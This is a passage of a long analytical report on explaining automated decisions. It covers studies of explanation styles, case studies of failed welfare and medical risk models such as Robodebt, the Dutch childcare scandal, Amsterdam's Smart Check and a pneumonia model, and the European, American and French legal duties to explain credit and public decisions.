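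- how strongly each fact about Sarah counted for or against her;
- what would have changed the result, such as doing no more than 10% of her driving at night;
- the case of Claire, a similar customer who had an accident the following year;
- the share of drivers like Sarah, by age or sex for example, who qualified for the cheapest price.

In an online study, 325 people each saw only one kind of explanation, or none. The kind they saw generally made no significant difference to whether they thought the process was fair or the outcome deserved. Another 65 people saw all four kinds applied to the same person. They rated the process lower when the explanation was a similar customer's case, especially compared with one that described what would have changed the result.

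Interviews with 19 people help to explain this. One participant said Joel's poor performance did not mean Jing would perform poorly too. The same participant approved of a loan refusal that told the applicant how much more income they would have needed. Others objected to any judgement based on statistics about other people, and better wording would not resolve that objection.

Most applicants receive one explanation from one lender, so the larger study is closer to their situation. It suggests that the choice between these styles matters little to them. Binns and colleagues point out that someone who applies to several lenders might compare explanations. Their participants were also judging strangers' cases and had nothing to lose, so real applicants may read more carefully.

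The researchers invented the explanations, so people can form views about fairness from an explanation that is not based on any real model. Binns and colleagues worry that a style of explanation could make decisions seem fairer by exploiting people's biases. If a bank chose whichever explanation produced the fewest complaints, it might discourage applicants who had good grounds to complain.

Lawyers would often be the people using an explanation in a dispute. For *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal experts several standard explanations of a credit decision, including SHAP values and comparisons with similar applicants who had received a different result. Nine experts completed a questionnaire, and the researchers conducted six interviews. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. They did not agree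 that any of the methods complied with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. They judged compliance largely by whether an explanation would help people exercise their rights, such as the right to contest a decision.

There were too few experts to establish how common these complaints are, but Górski reported similar difficulties among lawyers. If people who work on AI and law find SHAP values hard to follow, most applicants probably will too. State and colleagues also discuss the different interests of lenders and applicants. These differences matter because the lender usually chooses the method, and an explanation that is easy to contest may cost the lender money.

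Neither study tested whether an explanation helps an applicant find a mistake or win an appeal, the benefits that Rudin and others emphasise. Fairness ratings and lawyers' opinions are poor substitutes for measuring those benefits.

### Why explanations help so little

Better explanations might help. Post-hoc explanations may not be faithful and many are hard to read, so supporters of explaining the model can say that researchers have tested bad explanations. But unfaithfulness cannot be the whole problem. The apartment formula was perfectly faithful, because it was the model itself, and it still did not help people catch large errors. Explanations that Bansal and colleagues prepared by hand did not significantly improve accuracy either.

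The studies may also have used the wrong tasks. The maze experiments partly support this, because the same kind of explanation helped people with hard mazes but not with easy ones. It helped by making a hard answer easy to check. Predicting whether someone will repay a loan is also hard, but a list of weights does not make that prediction easy to check.

Chen, Feng and colleagues give a more general reason. A post-hoc explanation normally comes from the model alone, so it can help people predict what the model will do, but they cannot use it to judge whether the model is right without adding knowledge of their own. For example, a doctor who sees that an X-ray prediction relied on the word "portable" can reject the prediction only if they already know that the word has nothing to do with lungs.

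In their experiments, people agreed with the model more often when the researchers removed the information people needed to use their own intuitions. They also agreed more when an explanation matched their intuitions. Professionals should have better knowledge to add, so it is important to test them. But the mixed medical results suggest that expertise is not always enough, and Selbst and Barocas warn that intuition can also mislead.

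Another possibility is that explanations are better suited to finding a model's faults than to improving each decision. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could see from their model's formula that its main fault was overvaluing extra bathrooms, so they knew in advance which apartments it would misprice. The same formula distracted people who were pricing apartments. The weak results therefore give good reason to doubt that loan officers will catch errors by reading an explanation of every score. They give much less reason to withhold the model from developers, auditors or an applicant's lawyer, who have more time and are looking for faults.

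A bank could test these views against each other with its own officers. It could take old applications whose outcomes it knows, put false entries in some of the files, and randomly vary what officers see besides the output. If a feature attribution led officers to overrule more wrong warnings without overruling more correct ones, this would favour explaining the model. If they improved more when they gave their own judgement before seeing the output and were shown the repayment rate for the score, the bank should concentrate on how officers interpret the output. Explaining the data would gain the most support if officers or applicants found the false entries when shown each entry's date and source. If none of these led to better decisions than the output alone, the bank would have little reason to rely on explanations as a safeguard, and a regulator would have more reason to test the bank's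 decisions from outside.

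## Where the fault lay in systems that failed

When a real system fails, someone first has to work out whether the fault lies in the model, in the inputs or in how people used the output, whereas a bank that plants false entries in its files already knows what its officers should find. Investigators have done this work in detail for three welfare systems, one in Australia and two in the Netherlands, and for an American model of pneumonia risk.

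### Robodebt: an average treated as proof

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used an automated process, later known as Robodebt, to reclaim welfare payments from people it believed had under-reported their earnings. A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, reported on the scheme in 2023. The report's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), describes the steps. A computer compared the yearly earnings employers had reported to the tax office with what each person had declared while on benefits. If the figures differed, the department told the person to explain the difference online. If the person did not reply, or confirmed the employer's figure without adding anything, the computer divided that figure evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given, often the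 whole financial year. It then recalculated the benefit for each fortnight and raised a debt for the difference, to which the department could add a 10% penalty.

Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100. (These rules are invented and simpler than the real ones.) Someone is out of work for 13 fortnights, correctly declares no income and receives $6,500. They then find a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight for the other 13 fortnights, and the employer reports $26,000 for the year. Averaging gives

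$26,000 / 26 = $1,000 a fortnight

so the benefit due in each fortnight out of work appears to be

$500 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $50

The computer calculates that the person received $450 too much on each of 13 occasions. That makes a debt of $5,850, or $6,435 with the penalty, although the person owes nothing.

The yearly total and the arithmetic in this example are correct. The mistake is to treat the average as evidence of what the person earned in a particular fortnight, which the law required the department to establish. Professor Whiteford analysed official data for the royal commission and found that almost nobody with earnings had a completely stable income, according to ANU Reporter's *income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*.

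The case also gives some support to people who would explain the data first, because yearly income was a poor proxy for fortnightly income. In the example, the computer would have found no debt if the employer had given the exact dates of the job. But exact dates would not have helped someone whose hours kept changing. For years before Robodebt, the department had compared the same two sets of records and mostly treated a difference as a reason to review the file. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Robodebt mainly changed what the department took the data to prove, so the fault lay mostly in interpretation.

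By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. The Federal Court later heard that the government had unlawfully raised debts against 433,000 people, according to an ABC News report reposted by North Coast Voices (2021). The government repaid $746 million to about 381,000 of them, an average of nearly $2,000 each, and wrote off debts of $1.751 billion. A class action won them about $112 million in 2022, and in June 2026 the Federal Court approved another $475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

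Recipients could not find out how the department had calculated their debts, even though no opaque model was involved, because the notices did not explain the calculation. One sentence about averaging would have let the worker in the example see the mistake. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments explain their automated processes in plain language, let independent experts examine the rules, and face audits by a body with power over automated decisions. So describing the calculation can help people find a fault even when it is one of interpretation.

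Officials already knew how the calculation worked. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services had advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the scheme and reported that its rules accurately reflected the legal requirements. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), one official intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation, and another had misled colleagues while they prepared the Cabinet proposal. The commission found serious corrupt conduct by both, and none by the four others it investigated.

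Individual appeals did not stop the scheme either. Tribunal members cancelled some debts because averaged income could not prove them, but the tribunal did not publish those decisions. The department corrected those cases and went on averaging. It stopped only after two people had sued it in the Federal Court, and after the Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer, had advised that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence. This favours those who demand justification, because an accurate description of the calculation could not supply the legal grounds that the department lacked.

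### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority used a learned model to decide whose childcare benefits to check. The model scored applications by the risk that they contained inaccuracies, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). DutchNews' *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021) reported that one input was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and that Amnesty's researchers concluded this input gave applicants of other nationalities higher scores. The tax authority developed the risk criteria itself, and they also included dual nationality and low income, according to a news article reposted by the AI Incident Database.

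According to Amnesty International, an official then reviewed each flagged family but was not told why the model had flagged it. The official therefore could not tell whether the score came from a suspicious entry on the form or from the parents' nationality. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The accusations put families in debt and pushed some into poverty, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

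The model accounts for only part of this harm. Amnesty International's *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), a set of answers to common questions, calls the model a small but important and neglected part of the scandal. The model helped choose whom to examine, and officials then decided whom to accuse. The figure of 35,000 is therefore not a count of people the model flagged because of their nationality.

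The model's own fault was in the data it was given about each case. The tax authority could have seen this from the start because it chose the criteria. An outsider could have objected after seeing only a list of the inputs, as in the case of the Finnish loan applicant. But the list would not have explained what happened to a particular family. The reposted article could not establish why Leysner, one of the affected parents, had come under suspicion.

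Deleting the nationality field might not have been enough, because low income could have acted as a proxy for a migrant background. The model was also "self-learning", meaning it could adjust to new results without being reprogrammed. If those results came from its own flags, extra checks on non-Dutch families could have raised their scores again, as in the predictive policing loop.

### Smart Check: a readable model that failed its trial

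Amsterdam tried to avoid another such scandal when it began designing Smart Check in 2019. The model was meant to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation, so that the city could investigate fewer people and find a higher share of real problems. It left out nationality, gender and age, as well as postcodes, which might act as proxies. Its 15 inputs included a person's assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The city chose an explainable boosting machine, an interpretable model that lets developers inspect how each input affects the score.

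The city also gave journalists several versions of the model. It could not legally share applicants' records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and returned the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* presents the results, along with a warning that the city could not reproduce all of its earlier figures.

These are the rates for the original model:

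| Measure | Dutch citizens | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose the second row as its measure of fairness because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On the measure in the last row, the same model was less fair to Dutch citizens. The measures conflict because staff judged that about 47% of the Dutch citizens and 60% of the others needed investigating (calculated from the table). The city admitted that such judgements were partly subjective, so some of that difference may have come from the staff.

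To reduce the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose the training data contain 100 people from each of two groups, and staff marked 50 people in the first group and 60 in the second as worth investigating. If each marked case counts 1.10 times and each other case 0.90 times in the first group, and 0.92 and 1.125 times in the second, both groups look as if 55% of their members were worth investigating. The city made this kind of adjustment for people with Western and non-Western nationalities.

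Before the adjustment, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as other people. Afterwards, the two groups had almost equal shares of wrong flags. The next table combines figures from Lighthouse Reports and the Pulitzer Center to show who was more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage.

| | Caseworkers without the model | Original model | Adjusted model, before the pilot | Adjusted model, in the pilot |
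|---|---|---|---|---|
| By citizenship | Dutch citizens | Other applicants, by 30% | About equal | Dutch citizens |
| By sex | Women | Men, by 14% | Men, much as before | Women, by 22% |

The 2023 pilot covered nearly 1,600 real applications. The model reversed the biases, flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city ended the experiment that November, after spending roughly €500,000 on it, and went back to relying on caseworkers. According to the city's own analysis, they were biased against women and Dutch citizens.

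There is little sign that staff caused this failure by trusting the output too much. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry for Smart Check, one employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second investigated it, and a third made the final decision. These checks would have stopped some wrong flags from becoming full investigations. The city also trained staff to use the model's information and gave them instructions to guard against automation bias, and staff could refer applications that the model had not flagged. Sources disagree about whether caseworkers also screened the same applications without the model. The Pulitzer Center article reports that they did, but Lighthouse Reports found that the model had replaced the old screening, which left the city without a direct comparison.

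Much of the trouble can be traced to the training data. The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, and staff had marked more than half of those cases as worth investigating. The city's ordinary process flagged only about 7% of people. Suppose that half of the training cases and 7% of real applicants need investigating, and that the two populations are otherwise alike. The city flagged anyone with a score above 0.56, which in the training data means odds of 0.56/0.44, or about 1.27 to 1. Among real applicants, the odds would be

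1.27 × (0.07/0.93) ≈ 0.096

or a probability of about 9%. With that threshold, the city would flag many people who had probably done nothing wrong. Lighthouse Reports thinks that a higher threshold could easily have fixed this part of the problem.

Nobody has explained why the biases reversed, even though the model was interpretable and outsiders had copies of it. Chance may be part of the answer. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 15.0% of them and 12.3% of the men, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in nine without any real difference. (Those two percentages are invented to match the reported 22%.)

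The city's openness helped in some ways. An advisory council of benefit recipients and advocates persuaded it to drop several inputs, including age, although the council still wanted the experiment stopped. Lighthouse Reports also found that full-time parents were more likely to be wrongly flagged, and that the adjustment for nationality had made this worse. The city had not checked for that. But people found these disparities by counting wrong flags in each group rather than by reading the model.

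### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

Reading the model was decisive in an American project of the mid-1990s. Researchers were trying to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recall in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. A less accurate system produced rules that people could read, and one of these rules linked a history of asthma to a lower risk of death.

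The doctors on the project knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. But after some thought, they said the rule probably reflected a real pattern in the data, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment was so effective that fewer of them died.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 11% of pneumonia patients without asthma die. Among those with asthma, 5% die after intensive care, but 25% would die if sent home. The records contain only the 5% figure, so a model trained on them learns that asthma lowers the risk. If a hospital then uses the model to decide whom to send home, it will choose the patients with asthma, who most need to stay.

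The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, for example by retraining the networks without asthmatic patients, but they had no way of knowing what else needed correcting. If pregnant women had also received more intensive care, the networks might recommend sending them home too. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression, a simpler method, even though it scored 0.77 on one dataset where the networks scored 0.86 and guessing would score 0.5. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could fix it by changing one weight.

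Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to records of 14,199 pneumonia patients with a model of the form

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j)

β₀ is a starting value, each f_j is a curve that shows how one fact about the patient changes the risk, and each f_ij does the same for a pair of facts. A doctor can look at every curve separately. The model scored 0.857, slightly above logistic regression (0.843) and random forests (0.846), which are harder to read. This supports Rudin's view that an interpretable model need not be less accurate, at least for records of this kind.

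The asthma pattern appeared again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, which the original project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that those patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. The curve for heart rate revealed that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, apparently because staff had entered all such rates as zero, meaning "normal".

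The asthma case is the best evidence for looking inside a model, because the usual accuracy test could not have exposed the fault. That test compares predictions with other patients' records, and the asthmatic patients in those records had also survived because of intensive care. A tester could have changed "asthma" from yes to no and seen the predicted risk rise, but only if they had thought to try it. Someone reviewing the data might have noticed that hospitals treated asthmatic patients differently, but would not have learned whether the model had picked this up.

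The cause was nevertheless in the training data. The label recorded whether patients died after the care they received, while the hospital needed to know what would happen without that care. Whether this counts as a fault depends on how people use the output. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers the uncorrected model good for health insurance but not for treatment decisions. An insurer wants to know what usually happens to such patients, including any intensive care they receive.

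Smart Check belonged to the same family of models, but reading it was less useful. Doctors knew that asthma should raise the risk, so the curve for asthma looked wrong to them. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how the number of addresses on file should affect a welfare score, so a reader could inspect that curve carefully and have no reason to object to it.

### Where each fault was and how it came to light

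| Case | Stage of the fault | Who could have seen it | Inquiry that found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Interpretation: officials treated an average as proof of fortnightly income | Officials and their lawyers; recipients, if the notices had explained the sum | Legal challenges to the debts, then a royal commission |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Case data: nationality counted as a risk. Interpretation: officials acted on scores without knowing the reasons | The tax authority, which chose the criteria | Outside investigation of the risk criteria and their use |
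| Smart Check | Training data: subjective labels and unrepresentative cases. The cause of the reversed bias is unknown | City analysts, once they had results for each group | Tests of the results on real applications |
| Pneumonia risk | Training data: the label recorded deaths after treatment | Doctors who saw the rule | Reading an interpretable model |

None of these faults began in the model's calculations, but the four cases were not chosen at random. They are well documented because two became national scandals, one city opened its files, and one group of researchers wrote about a danger they had avoided. Finding out how often each kind of fault occurs would require a random sample of systems, including those nobody has complained about.

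The selection probably also leaves out faults inside opaque models. In the pneumonia model, Caruana and colleagues noticed that predicted risk jumped at ages 67 and 86, perhaps because of retirement and because doctors treat very old patients differently. They assume that less readable models contain similar jumps that nobody notices. Many organisations also do not check their models' results. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

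Outsiders can still find faults in an opaque model if they have the right records, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with the hospital algorithm.

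## What courts and legislators have required

Robodebt's notices left out the one calculation that would have let people see the mistake. A legal duty to explain decisions might have forced the department to include it, depending on what the duty covered. Some laws require an organisation to explain how its system works, others concern the data or the way staff use the output, and several combine these. They also differ in who receives the explanation, which is not always the affected person.

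### The logic involved

The most disputed of these rules is in the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018. Articles 13 and 14 require an organisation to tell people about certain automated decisions when it obtains their data, and Article 15 lets people request the same information later. In both cases, the organisation must give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the significance and expected consequences of the automated processing for the person.

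The duty applies at least to the decisions that Article 22 covers, which are those based solely on automated processing that have legal effects on someone or affect them in a similarly significant way. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to such a decision unless it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or they have explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

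That list does not include an explanation. Only Recital 71, part of the law's preamble, mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but nobody can enforce a recital directly.

In 2016, Goodman and Flaxman wrote that the GDPR would create a "right to explanation", without analysing the text closely. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in 2017 that no such right existed, because legislators had mentioned it in a recital but left it out of Article 22. On their reading, Articles 13 to 15 entitled people only to a general description of the system, which an organisation could write before making any decisions. They also warned that even trivial human involvement might take a decision outside Article 22.

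Selbst and Powles, in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, objected that both papers had neglected the most relevant words, "meaningful information about the logic involved". They argued that these words amount to a right to an explanation, whatever its name. The information must be meaningful to the person it concerns, who probably has no technical training, and it should at least help that person use their other rights. They would not prescribe a method of explanation, because a fixed duty to list the principal factors, for example, might rule out a useful neural network that its developers could explain another way. But they accept that organisations are not allowed to use a system for these decisions if nobody can explain it well enough to meet the legal standard.

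They also give the example of someone who needs to understand a decision well enough to tell whether they have a discrimination claim. That need is hard for an explanation to meet, because a single case seldom reveals discrimination (Edwards and Veale; Gillis and Simons).

How much the dispute matters depends on the model. A general description is enough for the invented loan formula, because an applicant who has the formula and their own file can work out the result. But a company that uses a large neural network could describe it truthfully in general terms and still leave the applicant with no idea what had counted against them.

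### When a score counts as a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells scores to lenders. One lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA for information. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but it treated the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that the lender had made the decision.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a credit agency makes an automated decision under Article 22 when it produces a score that a lender "draws strongly" on in deciding whether to enter into a contract. The Court wanted to close a gap in applicants' access to an explanation. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could ask the lender about the logic, but lenders usually do not know how the agency calculates its scores, and the agency would have no duty to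 explain them.

CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a Swiss legal commentary, summarises the ruling as meaning that a scoring company makes an automated decision when it checks someone's credit. But the condition about lenders matters because it makes the duty to explain the model depend on how people use the output.

In the German case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. Suppose the "high risk" warning in the loan example came from an outside agency, and the bank's officers still lent to 12% of the applicants with that warning. The Court set no percentage, so it is unclear whether the officers would be drawing strongly on the warning. Even a high refusal rate would not show how much they relied on it, because they, like the judge in the Wisconsin trial, might have reached most of the same decisions without it. Measuring their reliance would require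 comparing decisions made with and without the warning, which the bank could do but the agency that has to give the explanation could not.

### What the explanation has to contain

The Court dealt with the content of an explanation in February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet. An Austrian court found that the firm had broken the GDPR by failing to provide meaningful information about the logic involved, or at least to give adequate reasons for withholding it. A court in Vienna then had to enforce that finding and needed to know what the firm should hand over. According to CDBF, the Vienna court thought the customer should receive at least:

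- the data the firm had processed;
- the formula behind the score;
- the value the firm had given the customer for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data received the same value;
- other people's scores under the same rule, from six months before the customer's score to six months after it.

The first item is case data, and the next three describe the model. The last would let someone check whether the firm had applied the same rule to everyone, so it is closer to an outside test than to an explanation.

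The Court of Justice of the European Union required less. Its press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that an organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their personal data it used and how. Providing only the algorithm is inadequate because it is not concise or intelligible enough. CDBF adds that a detailed account of every step is also inadequate. The Court suggested that an organisation could tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, and CDBF supports it by citing the 2017 proposal by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell. Wachter and Mittelstadt had denied in the same year that the GDPR contained a right to explanation.

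The ruling therefore covers the case data and the part of the model's working that affected this person. For the loan applicant, a suitable letter would list the two missed payments and the recent move, and explain that the warning would not have appeared with one fewer missed payment. That would be enough to expose the false entry. The letter would not need to say how the bank defined default or whom its training data left out, since these are not facts about the applicant.

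The words "actually applied" also rule out an explanation that is plausible but false, so faithfulness is in effect a legal requirement. But the ruling does not provide a test of faithfulness, and the applicant cannot run one. The list of other people's scores would have helped, but it contains data about third parties.

The Court held that an organisation which believes an explanation would reveal such data or a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. A national law may not automatically deny access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. SCHUFA's original answer would therefore no longer be enough on its own. But the authority needs time and technical skill to examine a secret formula, and Edwards and Veale found Europe's data protection authorities short of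 money and expertise. In the Austrian case, which concerned a cheap phone contract, the customer still had to go through enforcement proceedings and a reference to the EU's highest court after winning a final judgment.

### Four duties in the EU AI Act

The GDPR covers personal data in general. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 regulates AI systems, with the most demanding rules for those it classifies as high-risk. Annex III lists many of these, including systems for hiring, credit scoring, public benefits, policing and the courts. Four of the Act's articles each cover part of how these systems must be explained.

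| Article | Who owes the duty | Who benefits directly | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Provider | Nobody outside the company, unless a regulator checks | Quality and bias of training and test data |
| 13 | Provider | Deployer | How well the system performs and how to interpret its output |
| 14 | Provider, with deployers choosing the overseers | Staff who oversee the system | Interpreting and overriding the output; automation bias |
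| 86 | Deployer | Affected person | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

Article 10 covers most of the input faults that researchers have found. Providers must examine where their data came from, how they labelled it and which groups or situations it lacks. They must also state what they assume the data measures. A provider that used the cost of care to stand in for illness, as the hospital algorithm did, would have to record that assumption. The article explicitly covers systems whose outputs influence their future inputs, the problem that Ensign and colleagues modelled in policing. It also allows providers to use sensitive data, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias. This partly answers the objection that a company cannot test for bias against groups it has not recorded.

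Under Article 13, a system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Its instructions must cover its accuracy, its known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. Article 14 requires providers to design systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output correctly, disregard it, and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

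Some evidence suggests that awareness may not achieve much. In one experiment that Buijsman reports, telling people how accurate a model was made little difference to how often they agreed with it. The power to override an output is more concrete, but evidence from Virginia suggests officials can misuse it. Black defendants there received harsher sentences than other defendants with the same risk score. Article 14 does not require anyone to tell the affected person whether staff used the output well in their case.

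Article 86 is the only one of the four that gives the affected person an explanation. Its text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, requires a deployer to give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

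Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also applies when a person makes the decision with the system's output in view. The accompanying recital is narrower, referring to decisions "based mainly" on the output. The loan officer who refuses every applicant who has a warning would clearly have to explain the system's role. It is less clear what an officer would have to explain after reading the whole file and giving the warning a little weight. Without the requested explanation, the applicant cannot tell which kind of officer made the decision.

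Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. If a computer refuses the loan by itself, the applicant should therefore use the GDPR to find out which data it used and how. If an officer refuses the loan, the applicant should use Article 86 to find out what part the system played. This division makes some sense, but applicants rarely know which kind of refusal they have received, and Article 86 does not mention data.

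BEUC, a federation of European consumer organisations, argues in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that courts should fill that gap by letting the Dun & Bradstreet ruling guide how they read Article 86. People can complain to a market surveillance authority about breaches of the AI Act, but BEUC reasons that they cannot use this right unless the explanation lets them recognise a breach. It therefore wants deployers to disclose the system's purpose, the specific data it used, how it used them and how it reached the result. The explanation might then reveal that the system relied on biased data or that nobody had effectively overseen it. BEUC also wants deployers to explain decisions without waiting for a request and, if they believe they owe no explanation, to quickly say why.

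This reading would turn Article 86 into a right to learn about the model, how people interpret its output, and the inputs. The reasoning is similar to the Court's, which also derived what people must be told from what they are entitled to do next. CDBF, too, expects the ruling to be relevant to Article 86. But BEUC campaigned for the article, and its paper recommends guidelines that would adopt this reading, so it is still a proposal. It also depends on deployers having information about training data that perhaps only the provider has.

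Most of these duties do not apply yet. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, adopted a regulation to simplify the AI Act on 29 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postpones the requirements for the high-risk systems in Annex III, including Articles 10, 13 and 14, from August 2026 to December 2027. The new deadlines have been in force since July, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026).

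The European Commission's proposed delay postponed the chapter on high-risk systems but not Article 86, which is in a different chapter of the Act. On that wording, the right to an explanation has applied since August 2026. A bank might then have to give applicants an explanation 16 months before its supplier has to provide the information needed to write one. But the article that defines high-risk systems is in the postponed chapter, so a bank could argue that no system counts as high-risk yet. A court may have to decide whether that argument holds.

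### Reasons for refusing credit

European borrowers have a more specific right under the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026. Article 18(8) covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data. The consumer can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effects on the decision. They can also give their view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision.

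The word "involves" makes this right easier to use than Article 22 of the GDPR, because a bank cannot avoid it by having an officer take part in the decision. The explanation must also cover how the model was used. In the loan example, the bank would have to explain the formula's logic and how the warning affected the officer's decision. Under a separate article, a lender that refuses credit after searching a credit database must identify the database and the categories of data it considered, so the borrower knows where to look for a false entry. Neither article requires lenders to explain their training data.

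American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, entitle a refused applicant to a statement of the specific, principal reasons. It is not enough for a lender to write that the applicant failed to reach the required score or did not meet its internal standards. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, and more than four are unlikely to be helpful.

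If a lender uses a scoring system first and human judgement second, its reasons for refusing an applicant must come from the stage the applicant failed. An officer who refuses someone with a passing score therefore has to give the factors behind that judgement. But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may give "length of residence" as a reason, for example, without saying that the applicant had moved too recently.

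The commentary also allows different ways of choosing the principal reasons for a scored decision. A lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just passed. The two comparisons can produce different answers even with the invented loan formula. The differences from the average applicant are 0.80 points for the missed payments and 0.48 for the recent move, as in the SHAP calculation.

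Now suppose that half of those who only just passed have one missed payment and a recent move, while the other half have two missed payments and no move. Their averages are 1.5 missed payments and 0.5 moves, so the differences become

missed payments: 0.5 × (2 − 1.5) = 0.25

recent move: 0.6 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.30

The main reason changes from the missed payments to the move. This model has only two factors, so a notice could list both. If a model had dozens of factors, two lawful notices could leave out different ones, and an applicant whose data contains a false entry might receive the notice that omits it.

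The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, stated in 2022 that a complex model does not excuse a lender from giving a specific notice. The duty comes from the Act and the regulation, so it does not depend on that guidance. In November 2025 the Bureau proposed to end claims under Regulation B against lending rules that disadvantage a protected group without intent to discriminate. It did not propose to change the notices, so an American applicant would still learn which factors counted but would lose an important way of challenging proxies and biased labels, which often cause unintended harm.

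### The French list

France has perhaps the most complete rule, though it covers only decisions by public bodies about individuals. Under the Digital Republic Act of 2016, a body that bases such a decision on an algorithm must tell the person so. If the person asks, a 2017 decree requires the body to disclose, in an intelligible form:

- how far and in what way the algorithm contributed to the decision;
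- the data it processed and their sources;
- the parameters and, where appropriate, their weights, as applied to that person;
- the operations it carried out.

The first item covers how officials used the output, the second covers the case data, and the last two cover the model. The rule also applies when officials make the final decision, so nobody has to settle first whether a decision was solely automated. Requiring the source of the data is particularly useful, because the loan applicant would learn which lender had reported the missed payments and could write to it. The list does not include training data, or how often officials depart from the algorithm in similar cases.

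France's Constitutional Council strengthened the rule in 2018. A public body that leaves a decision entirely to an algorithm must understand the algorithm well enough to explain to the person affected, in detail, how it works. So it may not use an algorithm for such decisions if the algorithm can revise its own rules without the body's control and approval. The ruling comes close to Rudin's demand for interpretable models in high-stakes decisions, but it does not apply where an official also takes part.

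The rule has exceptions. Parliament exempted the algorithms that individual universities use to rank applicants. In 2020 the Constitutional Council accepted the exemption on condition that, after admissions close, each university publish its criteria and how far it used an algorithm. Public bodies may also withhold information if releasing it would hamper the detection of offences. A French family in the position of the Dutch parents might therefore receive no explanation of a fraud score, even though the consequences could be severe.

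### Warnings to a judge

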